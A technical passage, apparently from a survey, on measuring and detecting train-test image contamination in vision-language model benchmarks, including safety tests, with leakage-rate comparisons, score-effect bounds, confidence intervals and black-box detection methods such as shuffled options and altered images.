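Instruction data are much smaller than web corpora, but developers often build them from the academic datasets that also supply benchmarks. *FineVision* compares four open collections of instruction data with 66 test sets, using SSCD and a threshold of 0.95. The rates are shares of training images. Multiplying them by the size of each collection gives a rough number of flagged images:

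| Training collection | Images | Share flagged | Flagged images (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineVision | 17.3 million | 1.02% | About 176,000 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 2.5 million | 2.15% | About 54,000 |
| Cambrian-7M | 5.4 million | 2.29% | About 124,000 |
| The Cauldron | 2.0 million | 3.05% | About 61,000 |

FineVision has the lowest rate, but it has the most flagged images because it is much larger than the other datasets. Neither figure measures how much of any benchmark leaked, since the 176,000 flagged images could match thousands of different test images or be many copies of a few. The matches in FineVision are concentrated in a few of its subsets and a few benchmarks, so an average across 66 test sets hides large differences.

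*20/20 Vision Language Models* reports that 0.19% of training documents matched items from 62 evaluations under DatologyAI's joint rule, which usually requires the text to match as well as the image. Most of the matches involve three evaluations: VQAv2 (0.071% of training documents), MathVista (0.064%) and OCR-VQA (0.025%). DatologyAI explains that these benchmarks share image sources with common training datasets.

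Laurençon and colleagues measured MathVista leakage as a share of test questions and found a rate of at least 6.6%, about a hundred times the DatologyAI figure for the same benchmark. The two studies used different training data and different rules, but their different denominators alone could produce a gap of this size.

### Matching sequences of image tokens

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LMMs-Eval*, a set of tools for testing multimodal models, took a different approach. They found it difficult to choose one similarity threshold that worked for every dataset, so they adapted a method for finding copied text:

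1. A pretrained network, the SEED tokenizer, converts each image into a sequence of 32 tokens.
2. The program records every run of eight consecutive tokens in the training images. Each image has 25 such runs.
3. It looks up the runs from each test image. A shared run counts as an overlap.

Zhang and colleagues interpret a shared run of eight tokens as an overlap of roughly a quarter of the image. The method can still detect a copy after large changes if they are close together in the sequence. If an edit changes only the last eight of 32 tokens, 17 of the 25 runs survive. But changing the 8th, 16th, 24th and 32nd tokens breaks every run, even though 28 tokens still match. How often the method misses a real copy therefore depends on which tokens each edit changes.

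One study compared more than 20 benchmarks with LLaVA's training data. The overlap exceeded 20% for several, including ChartQA, VQAv2, COCO 2014 and GQA. Some overlap is unsurprising because LLaVA's training data include the training splits of these four datasets. The examples include some identical images, but also images that merely look similar, such as charts in the same style, so a 20% rate by this method does not mean that one in five test images was in the training data.

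### The 84.46% figure

Yang and colleagues compared three benchmarks (SEEDBench, MMBench and MME) with three training sets (100 million images from LAION, the captioned web images of CC3M, and COCO-Caption). In the largest of their nine results, 84.46% of a benchmark's images had a CLIP similarity above 0.9 to at least one training image, which is one of the highest published rates.

Yang and colleagues chose 0.9 because pairs above it looked very similar in pilot experiments, which is a much weaker requirement than being copies of one original. Ramos and colleagues used a threshold of 0.95 on about four times as many LAION images and found matches for at most about 11% of any benchmark, though they tested different benchmarks. Some of the 84.46% may be real leakage if the benchmark took its images from one of the three training sets, but the amount can't be determined without a human check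 of the matches.

Their highest rate for image-text contamination, 33.13%, has the same weakness, because GPT-4 judged the captions of pairs that had passed only the loose image test. If an evaluation question asks which animal is on the beach, the caption of a different photograph of a dog on a beach would also give the answer.

### Audits from 2026

The June 2026 medical audit by Xu and colleagues shows how much the choice of descriptor matters. A smaller version of the image encoder SigLIP flagged 19.8% of the images in SLAKE, while a larger version flagged 4.2%. The larger version also flagged about 0.9% of the images in VQA-RAD, another medical benchmark, which is within the 1% that its threshold was set to allow.

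Xu and colleagues found no clear copies among the most suspicious SLAKE images, so even the 4.2% is better read as a measure of how similar the two sources are. They recommend VQA-RAD as the safer of the benchmarks they tested.

In November 2026, Zhang, Li and colleagues' *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* audited the tests used for programs that learn from human ratings to judge how well a caption describes an image. Three collections of such ratings (Polaris, Nebula and Spica) supply both the training and the test data for these programs. The audit counted a test item as duplicated only if its decoded pixels and caption were both identical to those of a training item.

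In the Polaris test set, 68.4% of ratings belong to image-caption pairs that are also in Spica's training data, and 50.2% belong to pairs in Nebula's. Polaris's training data contain 43.3% of Spica's test items and 24.4% of Nebula's. This is full leakage, because the human scores came with the images. Of the image-caption pairs duplicated in Spica and Polaris, 96.7% have exactly the same average score in both. Within each collection, the training and test sets share few or no items.

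The 68.4% falls to 32% if the unit is an image-caption pair instead of a single rating, because Polaris stores each person's rating as a separate item and the duplicated pairs are the ones that several people rated. The 68.4% is more relevant to the test score, which is computed over ratings.

The same audit shows that an image-only leakage rate can be much higher than the rate for full leakage. Almost half of the items in Composite, an older test set, contain an image that is also in the Spica training set, but only one of those items also has the same caption.

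Zhang and colleagues also repeated the search with looser rules, accepting a SigLIP similarity above 0.97 and small differences in the caption. The four large rates rose by less than one percentage point. Exact matching worked well here because the collections mostly reused the same image files. Such reuse is less likely among images gathered separately from the web.

### Why the rates cannot be ranked

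Suppose a safety test has 500 images and the training data have 10 million. If 100 of the test images each have one copy in the training data, the leakage rate is 20% of the test images but only 0.001% of the training images. Even if all 500 test images each had one copy, the rate would be just 0.005% of the training images.

Extra copies of a leaked test image raise the share of training images that match a benchmark, but not the share of test images that leaked. If each of the 100 test images had 50 copies, the share of training images would rise to 0.05% while the share of test images stayed at 20%. Searching for more benchmarks can also raise the share of training images without changing how much of any one benchmark leaked.

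The table shows the design behind each rate.

| Audit | Detector and threshold | Training data | Test set | Rate | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahajan and colleagues | RMAC | Instagram images | Four validation sets | Under 1% | Test images |
| CLIP | Trained duplicate detector | CLIP's training data | 35 datasets | Up to 21.5% | Test images |
| OpenCLIP | pHash | LAION-400M | Several benchmarks | 1% to 5% | Test images |
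| Ramos and colleagues | CLIP, 0.95 | LAION-400M | Five collections | 1.81% to 10.67% | Test images |
| *FineVision* | SSCD, 0.95 | Four instruction collections | 66 test sets | 1.02% to 3.05% | Training images |
| *20/20 Vision Language Models* | DINOv2, 0.95, and text containment, 0.8 (defaults) | Instruction data | 62 evaluations | 0.19% | Training documents |
| Laurençon and colleagues | Not specified | Common fine-tuning sets | MathVista | At least 6.6% | Test questions |
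| Zhang and colleagues (*LMMs-Eval*) | A shared run of eight image tokens | LLaVA's training data | More than 20 benchmarks | Over 20% for several | Test items |
| Yang and colleagues | CLIP, 0.9 | LAION (100 million images), CC3M, COCO-Caption | SEEDBench, MMBench, MME | Up to 84.46% | Test images |
| Rodriguez and colleagues | CLIP, 0.98 or 0.95 | BigDocs | DocVQA | 1.2% or 24% | Test items |
| Xu and colleagues | Two versions of SigLIP, about 0.98 | 1.85 million medical figures | SLAKE | 4.2% or 19.8% | Test images |
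| Zhang and colleagues (captioning metrics) | Identical pixels and caption | Spica training set | Polaris test set | 68.4% or 32% | Test ratings or image-caption pairs |

Even rows with the same denominator can be hard to compare. OpenCLIP's developers and Ramos and colleagues searched the same corpus but used different detectors and different sets of benchmarks. A descriptor finds some copies that pHash misses, but it also accepts some photographs that are not copies. The gap between the two groups' highest rates, 5% and 10.67%, could therefore come from either the detectors or the benchmark images.

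Comparisons between datasets are fairer when one team applies the same procedure to all of them. The rates for the four instruction collections are therefore comparable, at least as shares of training images. Rodriguez and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that BigDocs had less overlap than DocStruct4M on all but two of the benchmarks they checked. Even with the same procedure, a detector may raise more false alarms on a collection with many charts or forms than on one made mostly of photographs.

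### What the rates suggest for safety tests

The estimates that follow are inferences from the capability benchmarks above and from how the safety tests were built.

The most relevant evidence is for **web photographs**. A corpus the size of LAION-400M might contain between 2% and 11% of the ordinary web photographs in a safety test, the range Ramos and colleagues found for the five collections they checked. A larger corpus would probably contain more. VLGuard's Flickr photographs are the closest match to those collections. These rates do not apply to tests whose images came straight from a training corpus, as SPA-VL's did from LAION-5B. All of those images would be in the training data of a model trained on the full corpus.

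The leakage rate for memes is harder to estimate because none of these audits reports it separately. People repost and alter popular memes many times, so the true rate could be higher than for photographs, and shared templates would raise the measured rate further. Instruction data are a more definite source of overlap, since FineVision and the training data that Laurençon and colleagues describe both include 8,500 images from Hateful Memes, the same number as in that dataset's training split. A test that uses only the official test memes should avoid exact copies of these images, but some of its memes may still contain the same pictures.

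Images generated for a test should have a leakage rate near zero in any corpus collected earlier, except for the small share that closely reproduce an older picture. The rate could rise sharply in later fine-tuning data if developers reuse the published test.

**Typographic images** should also have few true copies in older corpora, but false matches could still make their measured rate high. A CLIP threshold of 0.95 flagged 24% of DocVQA, mostly by mistake, and pictures of short phrases on a plain background have even fewer distinguishing features than scanned documents.

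The highest well-supported leakage rates come from datasets that share an origin, not from web crawls. In the AICrowd satellite images, 93% of the test images had a copy in the training set, and the captioning collections show the same pattern. A fine-tuning set built from the same sources as a safety test therefore probably poses a greater leakage risk than a general web corpus.

Safety tests can also enter instruction data directly. *FineVision* lists OODVQA (8,488 images) and SketchyVQA (8,000 images) among its subsets, which together make up only about 0.1% of its images. Both come from a safety benchmark for vision-language models by Tu and colleagues (2024), and both appear with questions and answers. If these are the benchmark's own test items, the leakage rate for that part of the benchmark is 100% for any model trained on all of FineVision.

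## Measuring how much shared images changed a score

To find out whether the copies changed the score, an auditor has to estimate what the model would have scored without them, because a leakage rate doesn't show this. The easiest way is to compare the model's results on matched items and on clean ones. A better way is to also run that comparison on a reference model that wasn't trained on the images. The strongest design is to retrain the model without the matches, but this takes far more compute. The results below come from capability tests, so applying them to safety scores is an inference.

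### Comparing matched items with clean ones

Ramos and colleagues used ImageNet's 50,000 validation images to test an OpenCLIP model trained on LAION-400M. The test was zero-shot, meaning the model picked the class name that best fitted each image without having trained on ImageNet's labels. The researchers already knew which of the images had a match in LAION, so they could score those separately.

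| Validation images | Number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50,000 | 54.18% |
| Identical match in LAION | 271 | 60.15% |
| Random sample of the same size | 271 | 53.51% |
| Near-identical match in LAION | 2,281 | 67.65% |
| Random sample of the same size | 2,281 | 54.84% |
| Clean subset | 47,719 | 53.54% |

The paper's table lists the size of the clean subset as 2,281, which must be a misprint for 47,719. The model classified 54.18% of all 50,000 images correctly, or 27,090, including 1,543 of the 2,281 matched images. Without the matched images, it got 25,547 of 47,719 right, or 53.54%, which matches the table's accuracy for the clean subset.

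The total is a weighted average of the two subsets, where *c* is the matched share of the test:

total = *c* · matched + (1 − *c*) · clean

Subtracting the clean score from both sides gives

total − clean = *c* · (matched − clean)

Here *c* is 2,281/50,000, or 4.56%, and the gap between matched and clean images is 14.11 points. The gap therefore changed the total by their product, 0.64 points.

Ramos and colleagues take the gap as strong evidence that the model benefited from seeing the images in training. Chance cannot explain the gap, because a random sample of 2,281 images should score within about 2 points of the total, and the matched images score 13 points above it. But the matched images may also be easier than the rest, since a photograph with a close match on the web may be a clear, typical picture of a common object. A model could do well on such images without having seen copies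 of them.

The identical matches give some reason to doubt that memorization explains the gap. If it did, images with identical copies in the training data should score at least as high as those with near-identical copies, but they scored 7.5 points lower. The 2,281 images with near-identical matches probably include the 271 with identical matches, and if so, the images with only a near-identical match scored about 69%. Many of those matches are separate photographs of the same person or object, so the high score may partly reflect how common such pictures are.

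Matched images can also be harder than average. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, the CLIP paper, reports an apparent 20% drop in accuracy on the matched part of Kinetics-700, a video benchmark. Many of the matches were black frames between scenes, which no model could classify. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) criticizes CLIP's overlap analysis for assuming that matched images resemble the rest of the test. The CLIP paper had already acknowledged this problem and added that such differences could also hide a real benefit from leakage.

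"Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision" measured the effect of overlap on 35 datasets. For each dataset, it set a similarity threshold by inspecting matches, then compared accuracy on the whole dataset with accuracy on the images that had no detected match in the training data. Nine datasets had no detected overlap. The median overlap was 2.2% and the mean was 3.2%. Overlap changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points in only seven datasets, and two of those changes remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

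The largest increase was 0.6 points, on the bird dataset Birdsnap, where 12.1% of the images overlapped. By the formula above, its matched images scored about 5 points higher than its clean ones. Country211, a test of guessing where a photograph was taken, had the largest overlap (21.5%) but gained only 0.2 points, which implies a gap of about 1 point. The developers found that the training captions of the shared images often did not mention the location. A test image can evidently appear in the training data without much effect on the score if its caption there has little to do with the test question.

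False matches also shrink the measured gap. If half of the matched images have no real copy, and the model scores the same on them as on clean images, the gap will be about half its true size. An auditor should therefore prefer a strict threshold for this comparison, or use only matches that a reviewer has confirmed.

### When leakage lowers a score

Ramos and colleagues also tested two classifiers, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, trained on ImageNet's labelled training set, which includes some of the validation images.

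| Validation images | Number | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50,000 | 80.37% | 82.83% |
| Identical match, same label | 11 | 100% | 100% |
| Identical match, different label | 778 | 29.18% | 30.72% |
| Identical or near-identical match, same label | 812 | 96.06% | 95.44% |
| Identical or near-identical match, different label | 868 | 30.99% | 32.26% |
| Clean subset | 48,320 | 81.00% | 83.52% |

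The clean subset scored higher than the full set, so leakage lowered the total score here. Of the identical matches, 98.6% had different labels in training and in the test, and the classifiers usually failed to predict the test label.

Ambiguous pictures may explain some of those failures. A photograph of a monitor on a desk could reasonably have either label, and a model that had never seen it might choose the test label only half the time. But 29% is well below half, which suggests that the classifiers had learned the training labels for those particular photographs.

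The total also combines two opposite effects. For ResNet-50, the 812 matches with the same label raised the total by about 0.24 points, and the 868 with a different label lowered it by about 0.87. In a safety test, matches paired with refusals in training could offset those paired with helpful answers, so the total might barely change even if the model had memorized both groups. An auditor should therefore score the two groups separately.

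### Adding a reference model

A reference model can show whether the matched items are simply easier. If it never saw the images but also does better on the matched items, that part of the gap can't come from leakage. The auditor subtracts one gap from the other:

effect on matched items = (matched − clean) for the audited model − (matched − clean) for the reference model

Suppose a model has an attack success rate of 8% on matched items and 20% on clean ones, a gap of −12 points, and a reference model has rates of 16% and 22%, a gap of −6 points. About half of the first model's gap would then come from the items themselves, and the other 6 points could come from leakage.

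The subtraction assumes that easier items would help both models by the same number of points. This is unlikely if their overall scores are far apart. For example, a reference model that refuses almost everything has little room to score higher on the matched items. The auditor should choose a reference model, or preferably several, that scores close to the tested model on the clean subset.

Xu and colleagues used this design in their medical audit. They divided the SLAKE questions into 247 about images with a close match among the medical figures and 814 about other images. For each question, they computed the average log-probability per token that a model assigned to the correct answer, which is higher when the answer is more likely under the model. Their reference was BLIP-2, a general model from 2023 with no documented training on medical questions.

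| Model | Matched minus unmatched | After subtracting BLIP-2's gap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | +0.27 | +0.24 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | +0.03 | 0.00 |
| InternVL3 | −0.14 | −0.17 |
| CheXagent | −0.22 | −0.25 |
| BLIP-2 (reference) | +0.03 | – |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the overlap gave the models no detectable advantage. The mixed signs of the gaps support this, since leaking useful images should not make answers less likely in two of the four models. Qwen2.5-VL's gap is well above BLIP-2's, but CheXagent's is about as far below it, so both could be noise. Almost none of the matches were real copies, so the experiment mainly measures the effect of similar images.

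Most developers don't publish their training data, so it can be hard to find a reference model that was certainly not trained on the test images. The safest choices are a model whose training data is fully searchable or one released before the images existed.

### Retraining without the matches

Retraining a model without the flagged images measures their effect directly instead of estimating it, because the two models differ only in their training data. *FineVision* reports the largest such experiment among open instruction sets. The researchers trained a small vision-language model of 460 million parameters on each of four data mixtures, with and without the flagged images. Each run took about 20 hours on 32 H100 processors. Removing the images lowered the average score on 11 benchmarks by 1.6 points for FineVision, 2.7 for LLaVA-OneVision, 2.8 for The Cauldron and 3.7 for Cambrian-7M.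 FineVision already had the highest score and fell the least, so its lead grew.

These drops could come from removing the leakage, from having less training data, or from chance. The account of the experiment describes neither a control run with an equal number of random images removed nor any repeated runs.

Removing random images as a control would probably change the score little, because each mixture lost only 1% to 3% of its images. It would also be too weak a control, because the flagged images include charts and diagrams in the style of the benchmarks, which can help a model learn useful skills even when they are not copies. A fairer control would remove the same number of unflagged images from the same subsets. If that also lowered the score by 1.6 points, there would be no reason to attribute the original drop to leakage.

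Two training runs on the same data can also produce different scores. In *20/20 Vision Language Models*, scores for each capability had a standard deviation across random seeds of 2.47 points with the uncurated data and 0.82 with the curated data. Using the larger value, the difference between two runs, averaged over 11 benchmarks, would have a standard deviation of about 1 point if the benchmarks varied independently, and up to 3.5 if they all rose and fell together. These estimates are rough because the models and benchmarks were different. A single drop of 1.6 points could well be noise, but chance alone is less likely to have made all four mixtures worse.

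Removing training images similar to the test images did not change accuracy in the retraining experiment most like the zero-shot test by Ramos and colleagues. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) trained CLIP models on a deduplicated version of LAION with about 200 million images. They then removed 377,340 images that were more similar to an ImageNet validation image than any ImageNet training image was, and trained again. Accuracy on the validation images was 62.12% both times.

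This makes a large effect unlikely, but it doesn't rule out the 0.64-point effect calculated earlier. In the same pair of runs, accuracy on ObjectNet, a test with no detected copies in LAION, fell by 2 points. The procedure also kept some copies, because it removed a LAION image only if ImageNet's training set had no image as close to the test image.

A comparison of two training methods should include retraining both models without the shared data. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) did this with text models. A model trained on documents chosen by a selection method scored 4.13 points higher than one trained on randomly chosen documents. The researchers then removed benchmark text from the pool, selected documents again and retrained both models from scratch. The advantage was then 3.40 points, and each model's score had changed by no more than the ordinary variation between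 runs.

An auditor can also do the reverse and add copies to the training data. *Clean Evaluations on Contaminated Visual Language Models* (2024) deliberately trained vision-language models on test items. The score of one model, InternVL, rose from 0.1047 to 0.1499 on BLEU, which measures how many short runs of words an answer shares with the reference answer. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) describes a better-controlled version with text models. It compares a model fine-tuned on ordinary data plus leaked test items, repeated one, three or five times, with a clean model fine-tuned on the same total number of samples.

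Such experiments show how much copies can distort a score, but not how much they distorted a particular model's score. They would be practical for safety fine-tuning, where the training sets are small. A developer could fine-tune one model on the full set, one without the matches, and one without an equal number of similar unmatched examples, and repeat each run several times.

### The most that contamination can change a total

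If retraining is too expensive, an auditor can still calculate the largest possible effect. Let *c* be the contaminated share of test items, *L* the model's score on those items, and *L*\* the score it would have had on them without the copies. Let *K* be its score on the other items, and assume that the copies did not affect it. Then

actual total = *c* · *L* + (1 − *c*) · *K*

total without contamination = *c* · *L*\* + (1 − *c*) · *K*

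and the difference between them is *c* · (*L* − *L*\*). Both *L* and *L*\* lie between 0 and 1, so the difference cannot be larger than *c* in either direction. If 4% of the items are contaminated, the total can be at most 4 points too high or too low.

The measured score on the matched items, *L*, narrows the range. Because *L*\* must lie between 0 and 1, contamination can have raised the total by at most *c* · *L* or lowered it by at most *c* · (1 − *L*). For the 2,281 ImageNet images, these limits are 3.1 and 1.5 points. Without the copies, the OpenCLIP model would have scored between 51.1% and 55.7%, regardless of whether those images are easier or harder than the rest.

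The calculation applies to any score that is an average over items, including accuracy and attack success rate. The auditor must count contaminated items rather than images, because one POPE image affects 18 questions. If the total is an average of category scores, *c* must be an average of the categories' contaminated shares, so that a leaked item in a small category counts as much in *c* as it does in the total.

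When *c* is small, the bound can be enough to show that shared images barely changed the score, without any further experiment. *Aligning Forest and Trees in Images & Long Captions for Visually Grounded Understanding* (2026) used a copy detector to search its training data for 25,417 evaluation images. Manual inspection of 1,195 candidate pairs confirmed 15 shared images, or 0.06% of the evaluation images. Removing them changed the average retrieval score of each of three models by at most 0.02 points. The bound is little use when *c* is large, as in AICrowd, where the total score was 14 points above the score on unseen images.

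The bound holds only if *c* includes copies that the search missed. The auditor should therefore use the leakage rate corrected for recall and false alarms, or preferably the upper end of its range.

The other limit is the assumption that training on copies affects only the copied items. Training images that resemble the test images can also improve results on many items that have no copy. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found near-duplicates in LAION for 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings. When they removed the 8.3 million training images that were closer to these drawings than any ImageNet training image was, accuracy on the drawings fell from 48.61% to 43.22%. This drop of 5.4 points is larger than the bound for copies alone.

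The loss was specific to drawings and similar pictures, since the same model lost only 0.6 points on ordinary ImageNet photographs. A model can legitimately learn about sketches from other sketches, but its score on them then doesn't show that it can handle unfamiliar kinds of image. The same problem arises when a safety test uses one style of typographic attack and the training data contain thousands of similar attacks.

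### Confidence intervals for a small matched subset

The matched subset often has only a few dozen items, so its score is uncertain. The usual formula for a 95% interval, *p* ± 1.96 · √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), works badly for small subsets and for rates near 0 or 1. The Wilson interval is more reliable:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* · √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of items and *z* is 1.96.

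Suppose 40 of the 1,000 items in a safety test are matched. The model answers the unsafe requests in 2 of those 40, an attack success rate of 5%, compared with 15% on the 960 clean items. The usual formula gives an interval from −1.8% to 11.8%, which includes impossible negative rates and excludes 15%, suggesting that the matched items are clearly different. The Wilson interval runs from 1.4% to 16.5%, which includes 15%, so two answers out of 40 are too few to conclude that the model behaves differently on the matched items.

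CLIP's developers used the Clopper-Pearson interval, which is slightly wider and covers the true rate at least as often as its stated confidence level. For the 11 ImageNet images with an identical match and the same label, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 72% to 100%. A classifier with ResNet-50's ordinary accuracy would get all 11 right about one time in ten, so the perfect score is weak evidence of memorization. The 96% score on 812 images is much stronger evidence.

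The effect on the total usually has a smaller margin of error than the gap, because it is the gap multiplied by *c*. In the zero-shot test, the gap between matched and clean images was 14.11 points, with a 95% margin of about 2 points. The effect on the total was 0.64 points, with a margin of 0.09. These margins account only for chance, not for the possibility that the matched images were easier.

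All these formulas assume independent items. The 247 matched SLAKE questions concern only about 20 images, so they contain much less information than 247 questions about different images would. A bootstrap can account for this. The auditor draws images at random with replacement, keeps all the questions about each one, recomputes the gap, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the recomputed gaps is the confidence interval.

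Repeated sampling from a small subset can make a result look too certain. Ramos and colleagues also tested how often OpenCLIP found the right caption for a Flickr30k photograph. They drew 200 images ten times from those with an identical match and ten times from those without. OpenCLIP averaged 45.6% on images with a match, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, and 36.0% on the others, with a standard deviation of 3.1. They suggest that familiarity made the results on leaked images more stable. A simpler explanation is that Flickr30k has only about 230 identical matches, so each draw of 200 contained nearly the same images. With 230 images, the 95% margin of error is about 6.5 points.

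Another test compares the score after removing shared items with scores after removing random ones, and it also works for scores without a simple formula. *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* (2025) removed the contaminated items from three spoken question sets and recomputed each model's accuracy. The researchers then removed the same number of random items 100 times and checked whether the clean accuracy was unusually low by comparison. It was unusually low for one training mixture on the smallest set, which has 300 questions. They concluded that contamination had no major effect overall.

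An auditor who runs many such tests will find some low values by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual 5% significance level by the number of tests, which gives 0.14% for 35 datasets. A hundred random removals are too few to show that a result is that rare, so an auditor with many benchmarks needs at least several thousand removals.

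## Testing for contamination when the training data are secret

Every search described so far needs the training images or their descriptors, and developers of closed models generally release neither. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, for example, reports more than 1 billion training images and describes their content only in general terms. An outsider who suspects that a closed model was trained on a test's images has to query the model and look for behaviour that memorization would explain.

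### Shuffled options and missing words

MM-Detect, which Song and colleagues published in 2024 and revised in 2025, consists of two tests. Each changes an item in a way that should not affect the score and measures how far the score falls.

The option-order test is for multiple-choice questions. Suppose a picture shows a thermometer at 30 degrees and the options are (A) 10, (B) 20, (C) 30 and (D) 40. The test moves "30" to a different letter. A model that reads the thermometer should still find the answer, but one that has memorized "C" may not.

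The slot-guessing test checks captions by using Google Translate to turn each one into Chinese and back into English, which changes the wording but keeps most of the meaning. A program then hides one important word in each version, and the model has to fill it in, given the image and the rest of the caption. In the paper's example, the model correctly fills in "woods" in the original caption but fails to fill in "bike" in the reworded one, although the picture shows both. Song and colleagues treat this as a possible sign that the model was trained on the original caption. But the program picks the hidden words at random, so one can simply be harder to guess than the other.

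To check the option-order test, LLaVA-1.5-7B was trained with 1,340 test items from ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, added to its training data. The clean model scored 61.4% before the answer options were shuffled and 61.5% after. Three contaminated models averaged 70.4% before and 67.4% after. Leakage had inflated the score by 9 points, but shuffling removed only 3 of them, evidently because a model can memorize the answer itself as well as its letter.

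Song and colleagues then tested twelve models on five benchmarks. ScienceQA and MMStar are multiple-choice, and the other three consist of captions. The table gives the change in score, in percentage points, after shuffling or rewording.

| Model | ScienceQA (training) | ScienceQA (test) | MMStar | COCO-Caption | NoCaps | Vintage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | −1.1 | +1.3 | +2.8 | −0.6 | −2.4 | −0.7 |
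| VILA1.5-3B | +0.6 | −0.5 | −1.0 | +1.4 | +1.4 | +0.7 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | +2.5 | +0.1 | +3.3 | −1.9 | −1.4 | +0.3 |
| fuyu-8b | +1.0 | −0.5 | −1.2 | +1.0 | −0.2 | +0.9 |
| idefics2-8b | −1.2 | +0.3 | +1.1 | −1.2 | −5.1 | −1.5 |
| Phi-3-vision | −0.1 | +0.7 | +3.2 | +0.5 | −3.6 | −5.7 |
| Yi-VL-6B | +1.3 | +1.8 | +5.2 | −0.6 | −1.1 | +0.9 |
| InternVL2-8B | −0.3 | +0.8 | +3.2 | −1.4 | −1.8 | +0.7 |
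| DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.0 | −2.4 | −1.2 | −0.6 |
| GPT-4o | +0.1 | +0.6 | +1.9 | −3.7 | +0.9 | +2.1 |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | −0.6 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −2.2 | +0.8 | −5.3 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | −5.3 | −2.4 | +0.1 | −2.7 | +0.7 | −2.2 |

The paper counts a fall of 0.2 points on multiple-choice sets as minor leakage and a fall of 2.9 points as severe. It concludes that both open and proprietary models are contaminated, the proprietary ones more so.

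The smaller drops in accuracy after shuffling the answer options are too small to be evidence of memorization. When LLaVA-1.5 took the shuffled ScienceQA test, 10.5% of its answers changed from right to wrong and 11.8% from wrong to right, so the 95% margin of error for its change in accuracy is about 2.5 points. Claude's drop of 5.3 points is well outside the range expected by chance, but so is Yi-VL's gain of 5.2 points on MMStar, which memorization cannot explain. Models often prefer certain answer letters, so shuffling may change their scores by moving the right answer to or from those letters.

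The test can also miss known exposure. InternVL2's fine-tuning data include ScienceQA, yet its score on the ScienceQA training questions fell by only 0.3 points.

### Right answers without the picture

Song and colleagues also looked for contamination from the text-only training that precedes training on images. They gave MMStar questions, without the pictures, to the language models inside several of the vision-language models, with instructions to answer "I don't know" if unsure. Since MMStar questions are supposed to need the picture, a right answer might mean the question was in the language model's training data.

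LLaMA2-7B, the language model that Song and colleagues pair with LLaVA-1.5 and VILA, got 25.6% right. The other five scored between 3.4% and 13.2%. The researchers conclude that some contamination begins in text-only pretraining.

This is plausible, since benchmark questions circulate as text, but the evidence is weak. With the "I don't know" instruction, LLaMA2-7B got 25.6% of 1,000 questions right, and guessing alone would give 25% if the questions have four options. It declined 238 questions, so it got about 34% of the rest right, but clues in the wording could account for that. Without the instruction its accuracy was 44.8%, higher than LLaVA-1.5's 38.9% with the pictures. Song and colleagues attribute the difference between LLaMA2-7B's two scores to lucky guesses. If the instruction had changed only the 238 declined answers, about 192 of them would have been right without it, which is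 far too many for luck.

Adapa (2026), in *Beyond English*, translated ScienceQA questions into French. LLaVA 1.5 did substantially worse in French, which Adapa takes as evidence that the model had memorized English patterns, but a model with weaker French would show the same decline even without memorization.

### Changing the picture so that the answer changes

Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, edit the image so that a memorized answer becomes wrong. In their example, a road sign shows a speed limit of 35, and the question asks for the limit. The procedure has five steps:

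1. Pick another option at random as the new right answer, here 45.
2. Give GPT-4o the image, the question and both answers, and have it write a detailed caption for a picture in which the new answer is right.
3. Have an image generator, Flux with ControlNet, draw that picture from the caption and the outlines of the original, which keeps the layout.
4. Discard any picture that does not give the question one clear answer.
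5. Compare the model's accuracy on the original and altered items, and flag the model if accuracy falls.

After manual checks, 440 of the 765 items in RealWorldQA, a test of everyday scenes, were usable. The paper gives two different counts of usable items for MMStar, 478 and 495, out of 1,500.

Park and colleagues contaminated LLaVA-v1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B by fine-tuning them on a whole benchmark, including its answers, for one, two or three passes. They used standard fine-tuning and LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources because it trains only a small set of added weights. The contaminated scores below are for three passes of standard fine-tuning.

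| Model and benchmark | Clean, original | Clean, altered | Contaminated, original | Contaminated, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, RealWorldQA | 52.1% | 56.4% | 70.7% | 51.8% |
| Qwen2-VL, RealWorldQA | 70.5% | 71.4% | 85.2% | 46.6% |
| LLaVA, MMStar | 37.8% | 69.3% | 50.7% | 37.0% |
| Qwen2-VL, MMStar | 62.0% | 78.2% | 99.0% | 56.0% |

Every contaminated model did worse on the altered items, and every clean one did better. The table shows how many of the six contaminated LLaVA models this method and three earlier detectors each caught.

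| Method | What it looks for | MMStar | RealWorldQA | Needs a clean copy of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered images | Lower accuracy on altered items | 6 | 6 | No |
| CircularEval | A larger fall than the clean model's when every rotation of the options must be right | 4 | 6 | Yes |
| Choice confusion | Lower accuracy when right answers to other questions replace the wrong options | 0 | 5 | No |
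| Text-only accuracy | Higher accuracy without the image than the clean model has | 5 | 6 | Yes |

Outsiders rarely have a clean copy of a closed model, so the last column matters as much as the counts. Park and colleagues also rate MM-Detect as unreliable, but these comparisons do not include it.

Their method still worked when the contaminated models had trained on reworded questions or on a mixture of six benchmarks. It also worked with real photographs. They trained LLaVA on one photograph from each pair in NaturalBench, where the two photographs call for different answers, and tested it on the other. The clean model scored about the same on both, while the contaminated ones scored 16 to 46 points lower on the unseen photographs.

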